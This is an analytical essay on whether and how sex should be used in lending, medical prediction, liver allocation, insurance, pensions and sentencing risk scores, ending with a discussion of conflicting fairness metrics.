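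Some of this disagreement is about words. Paulus and Kent call such errors "algorithmic bias" and agree that hospitals should correct them, often by adding the attribute to the model. So the complaint that Grote and Keeling describe is usually a reason to use sex in a discharge model. But some of the disagreement is substantive, because patients who all want accurate predictions can still compete for the money to improve them. A hospital that can fund only one study, for example, might have to choose between improving its predictions for women and improving them for patients with kidney disease.

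### Why sex predicts the outcome

A second argument for different rules is that sex affects the heart directly but affects repayment through social conditions, such as pay, occupation and who looks after the children. The EU Directive makes a similar distinction by exempting differences in healthcare that result from physical ones. US constitutional law has long made an exception for "real differences" between women and men, which courts usually take to mean biological ones. A military college that must admit women may still set different fitness standards for them under this exception.

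Hellman thinks courts are right to look for causes but wrong to stop at biology. Knowing why sex predicts something can make courts more confident that the correlation will last, but it is not by itself a reason to approve of it. Courts have also treated some socially created differences as real. In *Rostker v. Goldberg* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government register only men for the military draft because women could not serve in combat, a difference the law itself had created.

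Hellman proposes that courts ask two questions instead:

1. Does past injustice based on sex plausibly explain why sex predicts the outcome?
2. If so, would using sex compound that injustice?

If the answer to both is yes, the use is presumptively wrong. Hellman applies this test to *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a case about military benefits. The armed forces automatically gave a married man an allowance for his wife, but made a married woman prove that her husband depended on her. Sex was probably an accurate guide to who had a dependent spouse, but largely because injustice had kept women out of paid work. On this view, biology matters only because a biological cause can help rule out injustice as the explanation.

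Hellman argues partly from intuitions about examples. A woman whose husband has beaten her is more likely to die in the coming year than other women, so an insurer that cares only about accuracy will charge her more for life insurance. The price is accurate, but it makes her pay for a wrong someone else did to her. Hellman treats this as a reason against the higher price, though other reasons could outweigh it. She limits her claim to governments and takes no position on whether private companies, which include most lenders, have the same duty.

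Hellman's test treats some medical uses of sex differently from others. Healthy men have higher troponin levels than healthy women, and injustice is not a plausible explanation for the difference, so the test permits a hospital to use a lower diagnostic threshold for women. But suppose a discharge model predicts a lower risk for women only because doctors missed more of their heart attacks. Sending women home because of that prediction would compound the harm of unequal care, so the test counts against using the model.

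Hellman's test supports keeping sex out of lending decisions where women default more often because of low pay or interrupted careers. It gives the lending ban less support in the several markets where women repay more reliably than men. Researchers do not know why they do. Past discrimination may be part of the reason, since lenders who demanded more of women would have lent only to the most reliable ones. Even so, a model that used sex accurately would get more women loans in these markets and would hardly compound the injustice. Hellman reasons similarly about risk scores in criminal justice. Women reoffend less, so a score that takes sex directly into account tends to help them, and she would presumptively allow it.

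So the causal argument explains the medical rule fairly well, but it cannot explain a lending ban that costs women loans.

It also relies on people getting the causes right, and doctors have sometimes been wrong about biology. Grote and Keeling cite research in which clinicians falsely believed that Black people feel less pain because they have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. Such beliefs are one explanation for why Black patients in the United States receive weaker pain medication than White patients with the same symptoms, or no pain medication at all.

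An established medical measure can carry a similar error. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays using a scale developed in a White British population in the 1960s. The scale accounts for little of the extra pain that Black and poorer Americans report. Pierson and colleagues, whose study Grote and Keeling discuss, trained a model on X-rays from a more diverse group to predict the pain the patients reported. The model accounted for much more of the extra pain. The cause may therefore lie partly in the knee, where the old scale could not detect it, although the researchers assumed this without proving it.

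Those examples concern race, but heart care calls for similar caution about sex. The Scottish studies could not show whether women received less treatment for biological reasons or because of bias. A hospital that says a difference is biological should therefore have evidence that does not depend on how doctors treated earlier patients. The troponin thresholds meet that standard because laboratories derive them from healthy people, but a lower rate of recorded heart attacks among women does not meet it.

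### History and social meaning

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, Hellman argues instead that treating people differently because of a trait is wrong when it demeans them. A decision-maker demeans people if the treatment expresses that they are less worthy of concern and respect than others, and if the decision-maker has power over them. What the treatment expresses depends on history and convention, and it can demean people even if the decision-maker doesn't intend it to and they don't feel demeaned. *Discrimination and Subordination* groups Hellman with Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, who also think that discrimination is wrong because of the message it sends about people's value.

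This account fits the history of credit well. Lenders who discounted a wife's salary in the early 1970s treated her as a temporary worker and an unreliable borrower, and they had the power to keep her from buying a house. A doctor who investigates a woman at a lower troponin level than a man sends no such message and, if anything, takes her illness more seriously. But a doctor who dismisses a woman's chest pain because of her sex demeans her as much as those lenders did. The account therefore separates demeaning uses of a person's sex from other uses, and both can occur in a hospital.

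The account is less persuasive for a modern credit model. Using a woman's sex as one of hundreds of variables in approving her loan does not seem to demean her. Using a man's sex in refusing him may not demean him either, since men have no history of exclusion from credit. Yet the Finnish tribunal found that a lender had discriminated against a man by giving him a lower score than a woman would have received.

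Philosophers disagree about whether such a man has suffered discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two views of which traits count. The first requires a trait to be socially salient, meaning that it shapes how people treat each other in many areas of life. Sex qualifies, so both men and women can be victims. The second requires the trait to mark out a disadvantaged group, which would usually exclude the Finnish borrower. Lending law protects both sexes, so it fits the first view better.

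Legal scholars have a related dispute about the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Supporters of anticlassification believe the government may not classify people by race, whatever its purpose. Supporters of antisubordination object to practices that keep a group in an inferior position. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes the first principle as protecting individuals and the second as concerned with inequality between groups. *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (Balkin and Siegel, 2003) traces antisubordination to a 1976 article by the law professor Owen Fiss.

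Both principles condemn segregated schools, which separated children by race and marked Black children as inferior. They conflict over affirmative action in university admissions, which classifies applicants by race in order to reduce inequality. The debate is mainly about race and government, but applying the principles to sex gives the following results:

| Use of sex | Anticlassification | Antisubordination |
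|---|---|---|
| A lender uses sex, and more women get loans | Wrong | Probably acceptable |
| A lender uses sex, and fewer women get loans | Wrong | Wrong |
| A hospital uses sex to find more heart damage in women | Wrong, unless physical differences justify an exception | Acceptable |

Neither anticlassification nor antisubordination fully explains the present law. Anticlassification explains why lenders may not use sex, but it needs an exception for medicine. The medical rule is consistent with antisubordination, which doesn't explain why a lender may not use sex in women's favour.

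People who care about women's status can still defend the ban as a precaution, because lenders have a long record of misjudging women and some could hide an excessive penalty by claiming it was accurate. Doctors have a poor record too, but the same precaution would do more harm in a hospital. In the simulation of the US online lender, leaving out race and gender kept few women from getting a loan, whereas a hospital that interprets troponin without regard to sex would miss heart damage in many women. Ignoring sex when interpreting the test would not prevent bias among doctors either, because they can see who the patient is.

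This defence seems to me too useful to leave out, but it is a practical argument that new evidence could defeat. The ban would be harder to justify if researchers found a large group of women whom blind models wrongly exclude, or if regulators found a reliable way to detect abuse.

Antisubordination is also harder to apply than it looks. Driver (2024), in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, shows that people on both sides of the affirmative action debate have appealed to it. Supporters say that the programmes reduce racial inequality, while critics, including Justice Clarence Thomas, say that they stamp the people they help with "a badge of inferiority". People could likewise disagree about whether a bank that offered women easier loan terms was remedying past exclusion or suggesting that women cannot qualify on their own.

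Siegel identifies a third concern in the opinions of the Supreme Court's swing justices, which is to avoid dividing society. In a 2007 case about school integration, Justice Anthony Kennedy voted against assigning pupils by race but said that schools could pursue integration by other means, such as choosing where to draw attendance zones. By analogy, a lender that openly charged men more would probably cause resentment, while few people would mind separate thresholds on a blood test. The present rules match these likely reactions quite closely. But people can resent a fair rule, and Siegel asks whether the concern about division is an account of equality or only a limit on how governments pursue it.

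### Walzer's spheres of justice

The philosopher Michael Walzer gives a more general reason to expect different rules in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), where he argues that a society's shared understandings assign different goods to different spheres, each with its own principle of distribution. The New York Review of Books gives examples from his account of American conventions, under which medicine should be distributed by need, higher education by talent, and jobs by what the employer needs.

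If medical care should depend on need, doctors have a reason to consider a patient's sex, because it can be evidence of need. *For and against Equal Access to Health Care* states more exactly that people with the same type and degree of health need should have an equally effective chance of appropriate treatment. Suppose a woman with a troponin level of 20 ng/L and a man with a level of 40 ng/L have equally serious heart damage. A hospital that uses a threshold of 26 ng/L for everyone would detect his damage and miss hers, even though their needs are the same.

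The same reasoning causes a problem when applied to loans, because if credit should go to people who are likely to repay, sex can be evidence of that too. Walzer's theory explains why a hospital should assess need and a bank should assess creditworthiness, but not why only the hospital may use sex as evidence.

A defender could reply that people in our society expect a lender to judge them by their own finances, which is roughly what the Finnish tribunal held. But many Americans in 1970 expected a lender to discount a wife's salary, and it is hard to show that they were wrong with a theory based on shared understandings. Those who fought for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act wanted to change the conventions of lending, so they needed a reason that did not depend on those conventions.

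Americans do not agree about how to distribute medical care either. According to *Defining the medical sphere*, Walzer argues that the country should set up something like Britain's National Health Service, because Medicare and Medicaid show that Americans already believe in distributing care by need. Other philosophers of healthcare defend a market. If shared understandings don't settle whether to distribute care by need or through a market, they are unlikely to settle which variables belong in a discharge model.

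### Judging people by group averages

A woman may object to a lender or a hospital that treats her as an average woman. Paulus and Kent take this objection seriously and show that it applies broadly. Nobody can measure an individual's risk the way a nurse measures blood pressure. A model estimates it from what happened to other people with similar features, and choosing different features can give the same person a very different estimate. Paulus and Kent observe that prejudice works in much the same way, since it also judges people by the groups they belong to.

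Removing sex from a model therefore does not make the model treat people as individuals. Anyone who always objects to judging people by data about similar people would have to reject credit scoring and most medical prediction.

The objection is still stronger in lending, because a loan decision is partly a judgement about whether to trust someone. An applicant's sex, unlike payment history, is not a record of what that person has done. A man who has never missed a payment can reasonably resent a lender that marks him down for what other men did. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson makes a related point when he argues that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect people's autonomy. A diagnosis does not normally judge a patient's conduct, so a patient has less reason to take a group average as an insult.

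Another difference is whether the decision leads to evidence about the individual. If a doctor keeps a woman for a second blood test because of her sex, the test soon provides evidence about her own heart. A borrower who is refused a loan gets no chance to prove the prediction wrong. But the hospital loses this advantage when it uses a group average to stop testing. Karen Humphrey's doctors, for example, wrongly considered her low risk partly because of her age. A man sent home without further tests because men at his troponin level are usually safe is in a similar position to the refused borrower. A hospital should therefore require better evidence for using sex to send people home than for using it to investigate them further.

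### Protecting sex in every decision

Some of these difficulties come from treating protection as a ban. On a rival view, sex is a protected attribute in every decision, and protection means that anyone who uses it must justify doing so. Hellman describes the law in much the same way, saying that a decision-maker who treats people differently because of a protected attribute faces a high burden of justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen similarly defines discrimination so that it is "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness".

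US courts already apply a version of this view to governments. In a 1975 case about a Little League baseball organisation, a federal appeals court required anyone defending a distinction by sex to show "a convincing reason, apart from convention". The same standard can forbid one distinction and allow another at the same institution. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Supreme Court required the Virginia Military Institute to admit women, but indicated that the school could adjust its physical training for them.

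Under this view, a hospital that uses separate troponin thresholds for women and men must give a reason, and it can cite measurements from healthy women and men. It does not need an exemption from the protection of sex. A hospital could not justify a model that rates women as lower risk because earlier doctors investigated them less. The federal duty to identify tools that use sex and reduce the risk of discrimination is already close to this standard, though it does not require a hospital to prove that each use is justified.

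A universal demand for justification would weaken protection in lending if accuracy were justification enough. A lender with good repayment data could then use sex, which Regulation B forbids. To keep the present rule, supporters would have to say that a lender's interest in better predictions never justifies using sex in a polar decision. They could add that a fixed ban is easier to enforce. The demand would then forbid using sex in lending and allow it in hospitals when the evidence is good. A context-specific list that protects sex in lending but not in medicine would give nearly the same answers.

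The two approaches differ most when nobody has written a rule for a decision. A charity might use a model to decide which callers get an appointment with a debt adviser. If the law protects sex only in listed decisions and this kind isn't listed, the charity may use callers' sex without explaining why, and callers may never find out. If the law protects sex in every decision, the charity must have a reason before it starts. The difference also matters inside hospitals, where a list that exempts all medicine would exempt both the troponin threshold and the model trained on unequal care.

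Requiring a justification in every case also has drawbacks. A small hospital may lack the staff to investigate every formula it uses, and the easiest way to avoid the work would be to remove sex, even from a formula that needs it. Supporters of the requirement could prevent this by asking hospitals to justify leaving sex out as well, at least where there is good evidence that it matters. The rule would then protect patients from careless decisions to use sex or to leave it out, which is a broader aim than anti-discrimination law usually has.

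## Which decisions do not fit the contrast between lending and medicine?

Some hospital decisions are polar because they distribute scarce goods, such as rehabilitation beds and donor livers. Outside medicine, the law still lets people use sex in a few decisions that are as polar as a loan. These cases make it hard to argue that sex belongs in medical decisions and nowhere else. A more useful question is what sex stands in for in each decision, and whether the decision-maker could measure it directly.

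### Home, rehabilitation or long-term care

A hospital discharging a patient must also decide where the patient should go. Teterina, Zulbayar and colleagues (2023), in *Gender versus sex in predicting outcomes of traumatic brain injury*, studied this decision in Ontario, Canada. Among 7,343 patients aged 16 to 64 who left hospital after a brain injury, women's odds of going to long-term care rather than home were 2.14 times men's. The researchers adjusted for age, length of stay, other illnesses, income and rural residence.

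They wanted to know whether sex or gender explained such differences, but Ontario's records list only sex. They therefore trained a model to predict each patient's sex from 281 diagnostic codes, many of which describe how the injury happened. A fall from scaffolding was a strong predictor of being a man, and an assault by a partner of being a woman. They used the model's prediction as a gender score from 0 (most "man-like") to 1 (most "woman-like"), so a man could score high and a woman low. The table gives odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals, for two destinations compared with home.

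| Destination | Women vs. men, without the gender score | Women vs. men, with the gender score | Gender score of 1 vs. 0, with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care | 2.14 (1.09–4.22) | 1.98 (0.98–4.04) | 2.14 (0.30–15.46) |
| Rehabilitation | 1.11 (0.93–1.34) | 1.22 (1.01–1.48) | 0.45 (0.27–0.77) |

Gender predicts discharge to rehabilitation better than sex does, but Teterina and colleagues' broader conclusion, that it better predicts discharge destination, does not hold for long-term care. The most "woman-like" patients had less than half the odds of going to rehabilitation that the most "man-like" patients had. For long-term care, adding the gender score barely changed the estimate for sex, which lost statistical significance only because its lower confidence limit fell from just above 1 to just below. The score's own effect on long-term care is highly uncertain.

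Even the rehabilitation result is hard to interpret, because the researchers did not adjust it for the severity or cause of the injury. Motorcycle crashes make a patient's score more "man-like" and may also cause injuries that need more rehabilitation.

One plausible reason for the gap in long-term care is that women less often have someone at home who can look after them. Teterina and colleagues suggest differences in family and social support, but their data do not record whether a patient had a carer. If this explanation is right, asking patients whether they have a carer would tell the hospital more than their sex does. A model that used sex instead would make the same prediction for a woman with a capable husband as for a woman who lives alone, and it would underestimate the needs of a man with nobody at home.

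Money also affects discharge destination. In US data on hip fractures from 2016 to 2020, *Healthcare utilization following hip fractures based on social vulnerability status* found that men had 1.12 times women's odds of going home. Uninsured patients had 2.83 times the odds of privately insured patients, presumably because nobody would pay for a place elsewhere. The predictions of a model trained on past destinations would therefore reflect patients' access to a place as well as their need for one.

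### Follow-up care

Hospitals also use predictions to decide which patients get help after discharge. A readmission model estimates the chance that a patient will return within 30 days. Staff cannot call or visit everyone, so they concentrate on patients whose score exceeds a cut-off. One common score, LACE, combines the length of the stay, whether the admission was an emergency, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. Hospitals typically treat a score above 10 as high risk. Unlike a loan applicant, a patient who wants help benefits from a high estimate of risk.

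*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) presents 11 questions, developed at Johns Hopkins University, for finding bias in such models. The questions cover the choice of what to predict, the data, the validation and how staff use the result. The researchers applied them to LACE and three other readmission models (HOSPITAL, HATRIX and Johns Hopkins ACG), focusing mainly on race and income.

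All four models predict whether patients will use a hospital again, not whether they need care. A patient who has trouble getting care may stay away while seriously ill, and a model trained on such cases will underestimate the needs of similar patients. Wang and colleagues used a checklist to look for possible sources of bias in the models. They found the most potential for bias in LACE and HOSPITAL and the least in HATRIX, but the checklist cannot measure how large the bias is. No study had tested whether any of the four worked equally well for different racial or income groups.

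The same questions apply to sex. The HOSPITAL score adds a point if a patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is below 12 grams per decilitre. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia below that level in women but below 13 in men. A man with a level of 12.5 is therefore anaemic but gets no point, and could miss out on help. A hospital would have to check its own patients' outcomes to find out whether this matters.

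Wang and colleagues think a uniform rule about which features a model may include is "overly restrictive". They also ask whether a model that predicts accurately for every group could still widen disparities, as one nearly did at the University of Chicago's hospital.

In UChicago News' *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*, the physician Marshall Chin describes a hospital that wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. Its analysts built a model to identify patients likely to leave early, so that case managers could clear any remaining obstacles for them. Adding postcodes made the model more accurate. But people from poor or mostly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so using the model would have directed case managers to richer, whiter patients. The analysts noticed the problem and worked with the hospital's diversity and equity committee on formal checks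 for later models.

The postcodes improved the prediction. The mistake was to give the help to patients who were already likely to leave early. If the hospital had offered case managers to patients with long predicted stays, the same postcodes would have directed help towards poorer neighbourhoods. Chin suggests another remedy, setting different cut-offs so that each group gets a fair share of the help.

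Sex could have a similar effect. In the hip-fracture data, men's odds of staying five days or more were 1.24 times women's. A model that used sex would favour women if the hospital helped patients with short predicted stays, and men if it helped those with long ones. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would miss this. The auditor would also need to check how staff use the scores, since Wang and colleagues cite a readmission programme in which the score and actual enrolment agreed for only 65% of patients.

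### Liver transplants

*OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Kwong, Lake and colleagues, reports that 24,376 adults spent time on the US waiting list for a liver in 2024 and 10,886 received one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the list, ranks most patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that estimates the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. A higher score moves a patient up the list and somebody else down, so the decision is even more clearly polar than a loan.

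The OPTN adopted MELD in 2002 because the score relied on objective laboratory results. It did not use sex, but it still put women at a disadvantage. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites research in which women's transplant rates were 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards.

Part of the problem was creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests failing kidneys and raises the score. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which makes their kidneys look healthier than they are. *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for the OPTN's board (Cafarella, 2022), reports that women received 1 to 2.4 fewer points than men with similar kidney function.

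The current version, MELD 3.0, took effect in July 2023 and adds 1.33 points for women:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and the other variables are levels of substances in the blood. Suppose a man and a woman have equally damaged kidneys and normal albumin (3.5). His creatinine is 1.5 mg/dL, but hers is 1.33 mg/dL because she has less muscle. The creatinine term gives him 4.5 points and her 3.2, and the 1.33 points added to her score for being a woman close the gap almost exactly.

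Sex is a proxy for muscle mass here, as Cafarella acknowledges. The OPTN's liver committee decided not to use muscle mass itself because no objective measure of it is widely available. It rejected cystatin C, another test of kidney function, because too few hospitals offer it. It also considered height, but sex had a larger and more consistent effect on the risk of death. The correction is rough because a man with little muscle gets no extra points, even though he has the same problem as many women, and a muscular woman gets points she may not need.

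OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation*, a guide for transplant hospitals, describes a separate field on the form for "sex for purposes of adult MELD calculation", which the hospital fills in after consulting the patient. A transgender woman who takes feminising hormones can therefore receive the points. All patients aged 12 to 17 receive them, whatever their sex, because the data show no disadvantage for girls.

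*Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation, notes that some adjustments to MELD seem to contradict its original purpose as an objective measure of disease severity. This criticism is weak against the 1.33 points added for women, because statisticians estimated them from deaths on the waiting list to make the score a better measure of severity. A man who loses his place to a woman under MELD 3.0 had been ahead of her partly because the old score underestimated her risk.

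The change seems to have helped women get transplants. Kwong and colleagues report that in 2024, men received 111.8 transplants per 100 years of waiting and women received 108.8, a smaller gap than in earlier years. But women still died at a higher rate before transplant (15.0 deaths per 100 years of waiting, compared with 12.4 for men).

Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025) found in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* that women's early gains faded over the following months. When the researchers adjusted for height, the difference between women's and men's transplant rates disappeared. A large liver may not fit a small patient, and extra points for kidney function cannot solve that problem.

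Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, go further and call MELD 3.0 a failure for women. That verdict is stronger than their figures support. Before MELD 3.0, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 92.3% and 92.8%, so the measured gap roughly halved while survival fell slightly for both sexes. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the new score narrowed the gap.

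### Insurance

An insurance premium is as polar as an interest rate, and sex predicts many of the costs that insurers cover. Women live longer than men on average, and young men have more serious car accidents than young women. The EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment therefore let national governments exempt insurers from its ban. According to FRA's *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's human rights agency, insurers in countries that chose the exemption could price by sex if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor.

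The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged a Belgian law that used this exemption for life insurance, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011) declared the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012.

The European Women's Lobby (2011), a campaign group, took the ruling to mean that charging women and men different premiums violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court's reason was narrower. The directive treated women and men as being in comparable situations when they buy insurance and aimed for equal premiums, but an exemption with no time limit could have postponed equal premiums forever. The court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong.

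The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had argued more broadly that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder to measure, such as how people live and work. The judges did not adopt this argument, though it explains better than theirs why pricing by sex might be wrong in itself.

The ruling still applies to new insurance contracts in the EU. Young women could no longer get cheaper car insurance than young men, but the ruling helped women who bought annuities, which had paid women less each month than men because women live longer. Insurers may still use a factor that correlates with sex, such as a car's engine size, if it affects risk in its own right.

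The United States has no single rule:

| Product | May the price depend on sex? |
|---|---|
| Health insurance for individuals and small employers | No, since 2014 |
| Pensions through an employer | No |
| Car insurance | Depends on the state; California, Hawaii and Massachusetts are among those that forbid it |
| Life insurance and annuities that people buy for themselves | Generally yes |

Insurers in Texas can charge women and men different prices for life insurance but not for individual health insurance, although sex predicts the insurer's costs for both. The rules differ largely because of separate political decisions about each product, and no single theory of discrimination explains the difference.

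### Pensions

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required female employees to pay 14.84% more into their pension fund than men on the same salary. Retired women and men received equal monthly pensions, and the extra contribution reflected mortality figures showing that women lived longer on average and so collected more payments.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that requiring women to contribute more to a pension plan because they live longer on average violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination. Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. Such a woman would have taken home less pay throughout her career to fund years of retirement she never had. The Court held that even "a true generalization about the class" does not justify treating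 an individual woman this way.

The employer argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court replied that group insurance always involves subsidies, since healthy workers pay towards the medical costs of sick ones and single workers pay towards the pensions of married ones. It also said that smoking, which was more common among men, might explain part of the difference in life expectancy.

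*Manhart* allowed employers to give each worker an equal sum to spend on the open market. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court held that an employer may not itself offer annuities that pay women less each month for the same contributions. Both decisions still stand.

*Manhart* is the closest parallel to the ban on using sex in lending, because accuracy is not a defence in either. But its reasoning does not explain why medicine is different, because it would also count against a lower troponin threshold for women. That threshold also relies on a true generalisation about a group, and some of the women it identifies will have healthy hearts. Title VII does not apply to patients, so the courts have not had to reconcile *Manhart* with this use of sex in medicine.

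### Sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors linked him to a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores were in the high-risk range, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

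In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the tool took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would be less accurate, and that accuracy benefits defendants as well as the courts. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. Loomis did not bring an equal protection claim, which would have challenged the use of gender more directly.

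Accuracy does not benefit every defendant. Suppose that 45% of men and 30% of women with the same criminal record reoffend, and that 80% of defendants are men. A tool without gender would estimate the risk at 42% for everyone:

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%

Adding gender lowers each woman's score by 12 points and raises each man's by 3. The women have a strong reason to want gender included, and the men have a weaker reason to object. A man whose score rises has no reason to be grateful for the accuracy, contrary to what the court's reasoning implies.

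The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports to warn judges that the scores rely on group data and that the company keeps its method secret. Loomis said COMPAS counted gender as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* remains the law in Wisconsin but does not bind other states.

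### Which explanations survive?

The liver score is the clearest counterexample to the view that nobody should use sex in a polar decision. Polarity still matters because it shows who will lose when a decision-maker starts to use sex, and therefore who deserves an explanation, but it does not determine whether the explanation is good enough.

A biological difference between the sexes also does not always justify using sex in a decision. Women's longer lives are probably partly biological, yet US law bars employers from charging women more for pensions. Biology justifies using sex more convincingly when it makes the same measurement mean different things in women and men, as with creatinine and troponin. Longer lives raise the actual cost of pensions rather than distorting a measurement, and societies can choose to share that cost.

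Concern for women's status supports the liver score and the result in *Manhart*. It explains *Test-Achats* less well, because that ruling took cheaper car insurance away from young women. The same concern would probably favour using gender in risk scores for sentencing.

The practical worry about hidden penalties explains these cases better. The OPTN published its formula, and researchers could check within two years whether it had worked, but Loomis could not find out how COMPAS used his gender. Lending today resembles COMPAS more closely, because lenders keep their models secret. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, since the EU banned insurers from pricing by sex even where they had accurate statistics.

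The liver score is also the best argument for relaxing the lending ban. A gender-blind credit model that overestimates women's risk makes the same kind of error as a liver score that underestimates women's need, and using sex can correct both. But doctors know why creatinine is a misleading measure for women, whereas researchers cannot yet explain the difference in repayment between men and women. The case for using gender in lending would be strongest if the cause turned out to be understood but hard to measure, as muscle mass is for most transplant hospitals.

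## How does the choice affect which fairness metric to use?

An organisation that decides to protect gender knows which groups to compare, but it must still decide what should be equal between them. When women and men have different base rates, it cannot equalise every measure at once. The best metric depends largely on whom mistakes harm, so a metric that suits loans can be a poor one for hospital discharge.

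### Choosing groups and choosing inputs

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups all compare groups, so an auditor must choose the groups before calculating any of them. That choice is separate from deciding which attributes a model may use. The UTICalc calculator, for example, estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. Its developers removed race from the model in 2022 because of concerns about bias, but they kept sex. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) then checked the revised model's fairness by comparing Black children with other children, but did not compare girls with boys.

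Some researchers try to avoid choosing groups by using individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an option where developers have little access to sensitive attributes, as in Denmark, which tightly restricts collecting data on race and ethnicity. But somebody still has to define "similar". The same troponin level can be abnormal for a woman and normal for a man, so a hospital would have to decide whether sex matters before applying the metric.

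### Two groups with different base rates

Paulus and Kent illustrate the conflict between metrics with two groups of 100 people. The outcome occurs in 20% of one group and 30% of the other. In both groups, a test correctly flags as high risk 80% of the people who will have the outcome (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who will not (its specificity).

Suppose women are the lower-risk group and men the higher-risk group. The last column of the table shows what happens if the test flags men more readily, so that a flag means the same for both sexes.

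| | Women | Men, same error rates as women | Men, flag means the same as for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 16 | 24 | 27 |
| Flagged, no outcome | 16 | 14 | 27 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Not flagged, no outcome | 64 | 56 | 43 |
| Outcome rate among those flagged | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Outcome rate among those not flagged | 5.9% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
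| Share of outcomes missed | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The test has the same error rates for women and men, so it satisfies equalized odds. But half of the women it flags have the outcome, compared with 63% of the men it flags, because the outcome is more common among men. Making these two percentages equal nearly doubles the men's false positive rate, from 20% to 39%, and halves the share of men with the outcome whom the test misses.

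The conflict follows from how the rates are related. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and PPV the outcome rate among those flagged, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If women and men have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the test produces no false positives or no true positives. For example, if the men's PPV stays at 50% and their TPR at 80%, their false positive rate is 34%, still well above the women's 20%.

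*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) credits Chouldechova with proving in 2017 that several common metrics conflict when base rates differ, and warns that a study reporting only one metric can hide the conflict.

### The impossibility result

The modern debate began with COMPAS, the tool that estimated Eric Loomis's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, which could be true even if ProPublica was also right.

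Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a fair score:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who will not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who will have the outcome, and y the average score of those who will not. If x and y are the same for women and men, then

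women: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

men: 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

Subtracting the first line from the second gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

The result applies to any scores, whether they come from a blind model, an aware model or a human judge, so a lender cannot avoid it by removing gender from its inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

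*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy even two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration.

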